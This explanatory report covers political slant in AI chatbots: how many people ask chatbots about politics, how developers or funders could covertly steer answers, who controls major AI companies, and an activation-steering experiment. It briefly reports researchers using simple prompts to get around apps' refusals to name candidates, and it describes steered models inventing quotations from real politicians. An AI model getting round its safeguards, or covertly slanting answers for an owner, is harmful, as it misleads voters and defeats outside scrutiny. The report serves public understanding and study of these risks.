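# Political Bias in AI Answers: Who Can Steer Them and Who Checks

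## What is the worry about who controls AI answers?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary language. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, use language models to produce their answers. People use chatbots to write emails and plan trips, and some also ask where a candidate stands on taxes or whether a campaign claim is true. A model's answers depend largely on its developer, the company that trains it and decides how it behaves.

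*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a common fear that, under this arrangement, the companies could alter their chatbots to steer what millions of users believe. The argument behind this fear has four premises.

1. Many people take political information from a small number of models.
2. A developer can change what its model tells all of them at once.
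3. Users cannot easily see the change.
4. Someone with power over the developer wants it made.

If all four premises hold, a handful of people could tilt what a large public reads about politics without the public knowing. Whether this would change readers' opinions is a separate question for persuasion experiments. The first three premises describe lasting conditions across the whole industry, while the fourth needs to be true of only one person at one company.

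### How many people ask

The lowest recent count comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about that year's midterm elections. About half of the 5,273 adults surveyed use chatbots, so most users were not using them for election information. According to a news summary of the same survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), about three quarters of the 8% wanted candidates' positions and 71% were checking something they had heard or read. Forty percent, or roughly 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for.

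Broader questions produce higher figures. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites estimates that 8% to 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how pollsters ask. In Verasight's April poll, *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Sixty-five percent never do, and only 1% prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Across 48 countries and territories surveyed by the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%.

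These surveys probably understate exposure, because people also see AI answers without opening a chatbot. Search engines now show AI-written summaries above their links, and 65% of Americans told Pew in 2025 that they see them at least sometimes. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* makes the same point from a May 2026 poll of 1,892 respondents, in which 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots and a much larger group was likely to get it through search.

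Conversation records suggest that politics is a small part of what people use chatbots for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.30 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them, using a definition broad enough to include a letter of complaint to a public agency. Users asked for information, drafts and help with documents far more often than they argued. The percentage cannot be generalized to all users, because the collections contain only conversations that people agreed to release or chose to share. Even a small percentage is a lot of conversations, given how many people use chatbots. OpenAI's head of consumer products, Adam Fry, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

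Many millions of people do get some political information from a few companies' models, but very few use a chatbot as their main source. A slanted model would mostly compete with television, newspapers, friends and social media for each user's attention.

### How a developer shapes an answer

A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Each error leads to small adjustments in the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on examples or graded answers to change how it behaves. Both stages can affect political answers. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that a developer could select training data so that the model defends a certain opinion. Fine-tuning gives more direct control, because whoever writes the grading rules decides which answers count as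 good.

A quicker route is the system prompt, the written instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. These may tell the model to be brief, or to give several views on a contested question. A developer can change the answers of an entire service the same day by editing this one document.

Web search also influences answers. For many questions, the model writes search terms, receives web pages and composes its answer from them. The search terms and any rule about which sites to prefer therefore affect the answer.

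A test from October 2026 helps to tell these influences apart. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked one OpenAI model and one Grok model whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races. In this forced-choice test, Convovo told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI's model mostly named Democrats and Grok mostly named Republicans. Parikh later switched off web search for a sample of 30 races. OpenAI's model still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, while Grok declined to choose in 27 and named a Democrat in the other three, according to a Ukrainian account, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). Parikh concluded that the OpenAI model's preference came from its weights and Grok's from its search terms and sources.

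Thirty races is a small sample, and the explanation for Grok is incomplete. Its training or an instruction could have led it to search as it did. Convovo noticed that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers had not written and could not read or remove. Parikh called them potentially hidden instructions, but nobody outside the company behind Grok could check whether they were.

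Convovo ran the test through the API, the interface through which programmers use a model directly, without the consumer app's instructions and filters. The apps refused the question. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. The objection has some force, because most users never use an API. But Parikh also found that simple prompts could get around the apps' refusals and that the recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones, so the filters had hidden the preference without removing it. Researchers like the API because it lets them ask thousands of questions cheaply, but *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that what they learn there may not hold for the app.

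### Slant, steering, error and refusal

Slant is a systematic tendency of answers to favour one political side, whatever the cause. Steering means deliberately changing a model so that its answers favour a view or an interest. A model can be slanted even if nobody steered it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* finds it unsurprising that mainstream chatbots give left-leaning answers, given how much training text comes from Reddit, whose users lean left, and from Wikipedia. A steered model might also look balanced in a test, for example if a developer had pushed a left-leaning model to the right and it had only reached the middle. Measuring slant therefore cannot show whether anyone intended it.

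Factual errors in AI answers are bad for voters, but they amount to political slant only if they fall more heavily on one side. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an analysis of 151,872 answers about contested midterm races from seven AI products. It found wrong and outdated facts about voting and candidates, with large differences between products and between English and Spanish.

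Refusals work the same way. A chatbot that declines to endorse anyone treats the parties alike. But *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. That refusal protects the ruling party's record. In *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (2014), the economists Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone describe a similar case, in which news outlets can hide scandals but cannot invent them. One outlet leans further right than another if it is more likely to hide scandals on the right and less likely to hide those on the left.

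They also use real coverage of a battle that American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in late 2003. Fox News opened its story by reporting that at least 54 Iraqis were killed and eight captured. The *New York Times* reported "as many as 54" insurgents killed, and added that Iraqis disputed the toll and predicted more anger against America. Al Jazeera's English website reported that commanders had no proof of their figure and that the only corpses at the local hospital were civilians, including a child. The three openings leave very different impressions, even though none has to contain a false statement.

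Gentzkow and colleagues separate slant into distortion, which is misreporting, and filtering, which is choosing which true facts to report. If Fox had written that there were no civilian corpses at the hospital, or Al Jazeera had written that the troops had certainly killed no insurgents, at least one outlet would have been distorting. The outlets did filter. Only Fox mentioned the prisoners, only the *Times* mentioned the angry reaction, and only Al Jazeera mentioned the hospital. Summaries can also filter. "At least 54" and "as many as 54" describe the same uncertain number, but the first suggests it may be higher and the second that it may be lower.

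In their formal version, the true state of the world favours either the left (L) or the right (R). An outlet gathers facts *s* and uses a reporting strategy σ to turn them into a published report *n*. With distortion, reports use the same terms as the facts, so a truthful strategy exists, σ(*s*) = *s*, and one can measure how far an outlet departs from it. With filtering, the report has to be coarser than the facts, and usually no single strategy counts as truthful.

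Their definition of bias compares two strategies, σ and σ′, that allow the same set of reports and rank them in the same order from left to right. Suppose a reader believes that the outlet follows σ′ when it actually follows σ. Then σ is biased to the right of σ′ if the switch tends to raise the reader's estimate of the probability of R, meaning that the estimate ends up above any given level at least as often under σ as under σ′. The definition fits a secretly altered chatbot rather well, because it measures the effect of a change on someone who thinks nothing has changed.

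Bias in this sense is relative. One outlet can be to the right of another, but calling an outlet unbiased makes sense only in special cases. For AI answers, this means that a checker can catch distortion by comparing an answer with the record, but can detect filtering only by comparing many answers, and people may still disagree about which selection was fair.

### How a model differs from a newspaper

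In 1870, almost 90% of the urban American dailies that covered politics openly advertised a tie to a party, according to Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture*. Readers of such a paper could allow for its slant. In theory, as Gentzkow and colleagues point out, if a report always shifts the truth by a known amount, a careful reader can subtract the shift. Slant becomes a problem when readers don't know about it and so can't correct for it.

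Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same edition, so rivals, scholars and angry politicians can examine what other readers saw, and a library keeps a copy. A chatbot answers each person in private, and the next person may get a different answer. The Algorithms+Elections Project measured this in the last days before the 2026 midterms. It sent the same election questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 consenting people in five states, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. That is a small shift, the results are preliminary, and the ratings came from two AI judges. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers said outright whom to vote for. The slant seemed to come from filtering, through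 what the answers emphasised, and a user who sees only one answer has nothing to compare it with.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that developers make many updates without announcing them, so a model with the same name may behave differently from one month to the next. A critic who complains about last spring's answers may find that nobody can reproduce them.

Hall adds that people treat AI more as an adviser than as a broadcaster, which may make them more open to its political cues. Hall also says that a company whose model writes the text is closer to an author than to a social media platform that arranges other people's posts.

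A model is easier to examine than a newspaper in one respect. Anyone with a modest budget can put 150,000 questions to a chatbot to see how it treats each party, while no critic could order that many articles from the *New York Times*. But these tests don't show the answers that users received. People still notice crude changes, as they did in May 2025 when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. A slight change of emphasis on one policy would be much harder to spot.

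### Who would want the change

The remaining premise is that someone has a motive to steer the answers. People usually suspect governments, and the Chinese refusals show why, but *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* argues that a developer might use the same training methods to enforce its own ideological agenda or interests. Pressure could also come from a funder, meaning anyone whose money gives them influence over the developer, such as an owner, investor, lender or large customer.

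A developer's motive for steering AI answers need not be partisan. Velez and colleagues built their experiment around universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, partly because AI developers have an interest in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that has studied such payments as a response to jobs lost to AI. Velez and colleagues think a developer is more likely to steer users toward such a policy than to take a side on abortion, where it has no evident stake. If they are right, testing only for a preference between Democrats and Republicans could miss the steering that developers have most reason to attempt.

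## Which funders could order a change, and by what power?

A funder who dislikes a model's political answers usually has to go through the developer's executives to change them. The staff who rewrite the system prompt, alter the grading rules or pick different training examples take instructions from those executives. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that executives are effectively left to decide the ideological direction of their models until better ways of measuring bias exist. A funder's power over them can come from a legal right to appoint and dismiss them, or from control of something the company needs, such as money, computers or customers.

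### Control through votes

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect directors, directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff. Many technology companies issue several classes of shares with different voting rights, so founders can sell most of the company but keep most of the votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

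| Developer and chatbot | Who controls most shareholder votes | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Grok) | Elon Musk | In practice, only Musk |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg's votes elect |
| Google (Gemini) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together | The parent company's board, which their votes elect |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | The OpenAI Foundation, for choosing directors | The board, which the Foundation appoints |
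| Anthropic (Claude) | Seven co-founders, except for directors whom a trust elects | The board, most of whose members the trust elects |

Musk's control is the most complete. SpaceX bought Grok's developer, then called xAI, in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), a filing for its public share sale, each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share one. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board. A later version, SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, put Musk's share of the votes after the sale at about 82.4%. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so his removal would effectively be his own decision, as Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters. The Council of Institutional Investors noted in a letter to SpaceX (CII (2026)) that the right to elect 51% of the directors would last as long as a single Class B share existed. The other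 directors could object if Musk ordered a political change to Grok, but they could not dismiss him for it.

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 60% of its votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). Page and Brin together hold a little over half of the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company, through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so they would have to vote together to force a change on an unwilling board.

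OpenAI began as a non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Its business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the business when the current structure began in October 2025, but it appoints all of the business's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation could therefore remove a board that let an investor dictate ChatGPT's answers.

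The OpenAI Foundation might be slow to act, because most of its directors, including Sam Altman, also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that it is hard for people in that position not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to create some distance between the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, has no vote on the company's board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, his committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

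The committee deals with safety and security, however, and a mild tilt in answers about taxes would probably not count as either. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware won from OpenAI. It says the most important is that directors must consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. That duty would not obviously cover political slant either.

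Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, divides control between its founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the Trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders own a separate company that has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

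The Trust chooses four of the seven directors, but only three of them freely. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for the fourth and let employees vote on that seat. The same applies if the Trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, is on the committee. The founders elect three directors, so a dispute over this seat could let employees decide which side has the majority.

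Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, gives the Trust more weight and reports that it can stop company decisions. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so outsiders cannot fully settle the question.

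OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's Trust both act mainly by choosing directors. If an executive quietly steered a model, they could respond only after somebody told them.

### Investors without control

A minority investor cannot outvote a controlling founder and may have no vote at all. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's business in October 2025, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation, but had no right to appoint a director. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes except where the law requires them. These investors can still make requests or refuse to provide more money.

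Pressure from investors has helped change who runs a developer. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed heavily for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The investors had no votes on that board, but they had the staff on their side. An investor who demanded that ChatGPT favour one party could not count on the same support.

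The force of a threat to withhold money also depends on how badly the company needs it. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) cites an analyst who said, when OpenAI filed for a share sale in June 2026, that the company had few other sources for the enormous capital it needed. Anthropic is in a stronger position. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand before its shares went on sale, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. One investor withholding money would do little damage to a company with that much cash.

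A sovereign wealth fund invests on behalf of a state. It has the same formal rights as anyone else who holds the same shares, but its government may care how a chatbot describes its rulers. It can also offer favours that a pension fund cannot, such as land and electricity for data centres. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has put money into OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In a memo to staff that *Wired* reported in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf funders a kind of soft power over the company, though he favoured seeking their money anyway. Researchers could look for such influence by asking a model the same questions about the funder's government and about similar governments that have invested nothing.

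### Suppliers, customers, advertisers and donors

Developers depend heavily on the companies that supply their computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than five times the $141 billion it had raised before going public. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic, finances it, owns part of it and competes with it. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the public offering, which reduced the further funding Anthropic could request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers Anthropic financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of the shares.

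Even Musk's SpaceX is a supplier to Anthropic, with a contract to provide computing for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

A supplier could raise its price, delay new capacity or refuse to renew a contract, any of which might hurt the developer more than losing an investor. None of this lets the supplier edit an answer, so it would have to tell the developer's executives what it wanted. They could then look for another supplier or make the demand public. If SpaceX made such a demand, it would also risk about $15 billion a year in revenue.

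A large customer has more direct influence over the version it buys. It can write its own system prompt or pay for a fine-tuned model, and its staff or users will then get different answers than other people do. Changing the public chatbot is harder, because the customer has to make the developer fear losing the customer's business. The American defence department put this kind of pressure on Anthropic in 2026 when it labelled the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Settling the dispute did not require changing Claude's political answers, but the case shows that a customer that is also a government can put heavy pressure on a developer.

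Advertisers have long paid for Google's and Meta's main services, and OpenAI now has an advertising business too. In January 2026 it announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan or cheapest paid plan. It said advertisements would not influence answers and would appear separately, with clear labels. For the test, it also barred advertisements near sensitive subjects, including politics.

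Outsiders can check the visible parts of this rule. They can ask political questions from ordinary accounts and record whether an advertisement appears and whether it is labeled. They can also ask about an advertiser and its competitors before and after an advertising campaign begins. Comparing a free account with an expensive one is of limited use. If both used the same model and OpenAI had fine-tuned it to favor advertisers, both would show the bias. If they used different models, the answers might differ for reasons unrelated to advertising. Only someone with access to the grading rules, training data and messages between the sales and research teams could check whether the separation holds inside the company.

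A single advertiser would usually have little power over a company with thousands of others, so advertisers' shared preferences matter more. Many dislike controversy, so a developer that wants their money may prefer bland answers or refusals on divisive subjects, even if no advertiser asks for them. Advertising could also encourage divisive answers. The law professor Maurice Stucke argues in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* that advertising has led social media companies to promote divisive material because such material holds attention. Either tendency could change which political facts people see, though not necessarily in a party's favour.

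Philanthropic donors matter mainly because OpenAI started as a charity. A donor can attach conditions to a gift or decline to give again, but normally gets no shares or votes. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and undo its conversion into a business. O'Brien reports that a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had filed too late. The verdict did not settle whether a donor who sued in time could have forced a change. The attorneys general obtained far more from OpenAI than Musk did, because they supervise charities and could have opposed the restructuring.

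### Orders, guesses and shared opinions

A funder's wishes can affect a model even if the funder never gives an order. Suppose an owner has often attacked trade unions in public. An employee writing the rules for grading answers about labour law has two drafts that seem equally defensible, and picks the one the owner would like better. The owner did not ask for this and may never hear of it, but the employee would have chosen differently under another owner.

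Most staff at a developer may also hold similar political opinions, in which case an answer that reflects those opinions may seem neutral to all of them. This slant need not serve any funder, and it may annoy the largest one. In the summer of 2025, Hall and colleagues asked Americans to rate answers from the main models. The raters placed Grok furthest to the left, although Musk has campaigned against "woke" AI.

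These three causes leave different evidence. An order may leave a message, a meeting record or a sudden edit to a system prompt, and sometimes the owner announces it, as Musk has done with Grok. An employee who guesses what the owner wants leaves no instruction to find, so researchers would have to show that answers changed after the owner's opinions became known or after the company changed hands. A slant that comes from shared opinions should last through a change of owner as long as the staff stay. In practice the causes mix, because owners choose executives, executives hire staff, and people who dislike an owner's politics may leave.

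Staff can also block an owner's order. Changing a model usually takes several people's work, and any of them can object, resign or tell a journalist. The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI showed how much a company fears losing its researchers all at once. This protection works best against orders that most staff find outrageous and does little against small changes that most of them like.

For similar reasons, a funder's political donations do not show that anyone altered a model's answers. A donor may give to a campaign out of conviction, to gain access to officials, or to encourage light regulation, but somebody would still have to change the model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave heavily to a group that supports President Trump, yet in Convovo's forced-choice test OpenAI's model mostly named Democrats. That result does not rule out interference, since the model might have leaned further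 left before. A donation gives researchers a reason to test for a particular slant. To show that the donor caused one, they would need dated answers from before and after, and some evidence of how the donor's wishes reached the people who train the model.

### Would competition limit any one owner?

In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, an essay for the *Fordham Law Review*, Stucke argues that too few companies control how people find political information. The argument is based on "grounding", a model's use of search results in its answers. Training data soon goes out of date and retraining is slow and expensive, so a model needs search results for this week's news, and better results produce better answers.

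Google has about 90% of the general search market outside China and receives nine times as many queries a day as its rivals combined. A court found that Microsoft would need 17.5 years to collect the data on searches and clicks that Google collects in 13 months. Google uses these data to improve its results, which attracts more users and produces more data. Stucke infers that other developers must either rely on Google, which has reason to favour its own Gemini, or give worse answers about recent events. OpenAI asked Google for a search partnership, and Google refused.

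If Stucke is right, Google could influence the political answers of chatbots it does not own. Models tend to use the first page of search results, so a news site that Google moved to the second page could disappear from their answers too. Publishers have little power to resist. They can let Google use their articles in AI-written summaries, which reduce their readership, or leave Google's search index and lose the readers it sends them.

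In October 2025, Stucke asked chatbots about the political commentator Charlie Kirk, whom a gunman had killed the month before. Gemini described the killing correctly, while ChatGPT and Claude answered as if Kirk were alive. This is weak evidence that Google's index matters. ChatGPT and Claude could also search the web by then, and any search engine would have found such a famous event, so more likely they did not search. Google's advantage should matter more for obscure or local questions, such as a county candidate's record, which this example did not test.

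The usual reply is that several developers compete, and their owners want different things. In Convovo's test, OpenAI's model and Grok mostly chose opposite parties, so neither Altman nor Musk was deciding what every chatbot would recommend. Hall thinks this competition could produce models with different, informed political views, or it could give billionaires even more control over political media than they have now. The companies are also less separate than they appear, because Google and SpaceX both sell computing to Anthropic.

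Open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, also limit owners' control. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run, study and fine-tune a copy. An owner who later wants different answers cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. But a copy keeps any slant its developer trained into it unless someone removes that slant, and it still needs a search engine for recent news. Most people also use a company's app rather than run a model themselves, so control over the answers usually passes to another company.

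American courts have done little about the dependence on search that worries Stucke. After ruling that Google's search monopoly was illegal, Judge Amit Mehta ordered limited remedies, partly because he believed AI might weaken Google's position. Stucke wants states to pass versions of two bills that stalled in Congress. One would have stopped dominant companies from favouring their own products, and the other from owning businesses that create a conflict of interest. Either could give rival chatbots fairer access to search results but would not take away Musk's power over Grok or Zuckerberg's over Meta AI.

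## How can an owner change a model's political answers?

Once executives accept an owner's demand, their staff can carry it out in six ways. They can change the model's training text, fine-tune it, rewrite its system prompt, control its search results, filter its answers, or adjust the numbers it computes while answering. The speeds and costs below are rough because they depend on the model's size.

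| What staff change | Speed | Cost | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Months | Very high, because it takes a new training run | Different answers on many subjects when a new model comes out |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Moderate: examples, graders and computing time | A shift in answers between one version and the next |
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing | A sudden shift, and new wording if the developer publishes the prompt |
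| Search and sources | Hours to days | Low | Different websites among the citations |
| Output filter | Hours to days | Low, plus some computing for each answer | Refusals, deleted answers, or a gap between the app and the API |
| Internal activity | Hours to days, after research to find what to adjust | Low for a small model, uncertain for a large one | Changed answers, with no new wording or sources to explain them |

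An outsider needs a record of earlier answers to notice a shift. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) built one by giving 12 models a survey of more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Such a record can show that answers changed after a particular update, but usually not which of the six methods the developer used or why.

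### Changing what the model learns

In June 2025, Musk announced a plan to use the slowest and most expensive method, retraining. According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), he wrote that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors, and would then retrain on the result. He also asked users of X, his social network, for "divisive facts", by which he meant claims that are politically incorrect but true.

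Many of the replies were false. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) lists claims that second-hand smoke does not exist, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. As these claims suggest, the main side effect of rewriting training text to suit an opinion is that the model may also become worse at answering ordinary questions, because it learns medicine and history from the same text as politics. Musk's posts are good evidence of what he wanted, but not of what xAI later did with its training text.

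Fine-tuning is cheaper because it starts from a finished model. The people or models that grade the model's answers usually follow a written standard. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, complains in its policy brief *AI Transparency* that most developers publish no comparable standards. It adds that even the published standards are too vague for outsiders to check whether a model follows them. The second complaint is fair. If a rule requires a model to present several views on contested questions, the graders must decide which questions are contested, so their own opinions can still shape the answers.

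A developer may also have a standard that the public never sees. According to the brief, a whistleblower gave Reuters Meta's 200-page internal rules for its chatbots in 2025, and Meta deleted some passages about conversations with children only after journalists asked about them. Those passages were not about elections, but such a document could just as easily contain a rule about how to discuss a tax or a candidate.

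Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's political answers. The brief cites a study that gave 24 models political orientation tests. The only model that did not lean left was one its makers had fine-tuned to lean right. The side effects are hard to predict, because training on one subject can change answers on others. For example, a developer who rewards harsh answers about immigration might get a model that is harsher about everything.

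### Changing instructions, sources and filters

An owner can change a model's answers by editing its system prompt, without retraining the model, as Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI explained to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. But a sentence added to the prompt applies to every conversation, including those its writer didn't have in mind. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

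Without changing the instructions, a developer can also change which websites the model may search or prefer. Miyazaki and Hall invented voter profiles for a Japanese election, varying details such as gender, region and policy views, and asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of eleven parties each voter should choose, collecting 36,300 answers. Searching X strengthened the models' tendency to recommend left-wing parties, according to Stanford FSI, the university institute that summarised the study. Someone who knew only American politics might have expected the opposite. The models also retrieved pages from the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper and classified them as news media. A rule to trust news sites would therefore have let in a party's own publication.

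Output filters act last, checking an answer before the user sees it, and can block it or replace it with a refusal. A filter is good at stopping particular words or subjects, but it cannot make a model argue for a different tax policy. Its usual side effect is blocking harmless answers. Filtering is the easiest of the six methods to notice, because people complain when a chatbot refuses an ordinary question.

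### Changing the model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can look for a pattern in these numbers that is associated with an idea, then strengthen or remove that pattern as the model writes. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) did this for party politics in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta.

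Tam first gave the model 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and recorded the activations at each of its 32 layers. For each layer, Tam fitted a probe, a formula that multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation *h* by a weight and adds up the results. A high total suggests a Republican author and a low total a Democratic one. Together the weights define a direction *w*. Moving *h* along *w* raises the total, and moving it the opposite way lowers it.

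Tam scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher total than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. Probes on the first few layers scored between 0.53 and 0.70, the layer 14 probe passed 0.92, and the layer 18 probe reached 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held back from the fitting. The model did much worse when Tam asked it directly for the author's party, getting 64.4% right. Many of the tweets contain no politics, which makes a forced guess harder, but Tam also concludes that the model holds more partisan information than its answers reveal.

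Tam then intervened at layer 18, where the pattern was already clear and many layers remained to act on a change. With *w* scaled to a length of one, there were two kinds of change:

- Removal: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*
- Pushing: *h*′ = *h* + α*w*

The product *h* · *w* measures how far the activation already points in the partisan direction, and removal subtracts that component. Pushing shifts the activation along the same direction, to the left when α is negative and to the right when α is positive. Each push was 15% to 30% of the length of *h*. The later layers then used *h*′ in place of *h*.

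Tam tried this on 150 prompts, many of them unfinished sentences about disputed policies. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by writing that every American would have comprehensive health insurance. When pushed right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". On a $15 minimum wage, the model wrote when pushed left that a study from the Economic Policy Institute found gains for about 41 million workers. When pushed right, it wrote that a study from the libertarian Cato Institute put the cost at $1,200 a year for the average family.

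The pushes also changed answers to questions that did not mention politics. When asked for the best places in America to move to, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. Neither push had much effect on advice about which car to buy.

The most troubling side effect was that the model invented statements by real people. Even the gentlest push to the right made it attribute a warning about tax increases to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. Other answers did the same with doctors and politicians, usually ones whose known views fitted the direction of the push. Tam could not trace the statements to anything these people had said. The model also invented a newspaper byline after Tam had removed the partisan part, so pushing was not the only cause. Small models often make things up,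 but a false quotation from a plausible person is a bad error in a political answer because readers are likely to believe it.

Tam writes that the method "reliably flips stances", but some of the paper's own examples don't support that. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether Tam pushed it left or right. When Tam pushed it left on adding seats to the Supreme Court, a largely Democratic proposal, it invented a quotation from Barack Obama opposing the idea.

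Removal did not reliably make answers neutral either. With the partisan part removed, the model still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that slant may be spread across the model's weights, that partisanship may involve more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what was removed at layer 18. A developer would therefore find it harder to balance a model with this method than to tilt it.

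Tam trained a second kind of network to see what the direction consisted of, breaking activations into 32,768 simpler features. Five of the ten features that counted most toward predicting party were recognisable political themes. One responded to Republican complaints about the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and another to Democratic language about voting rights. In principle, a developer could adjust one theme without changing the others, although Tam adjusted only the combined direction.

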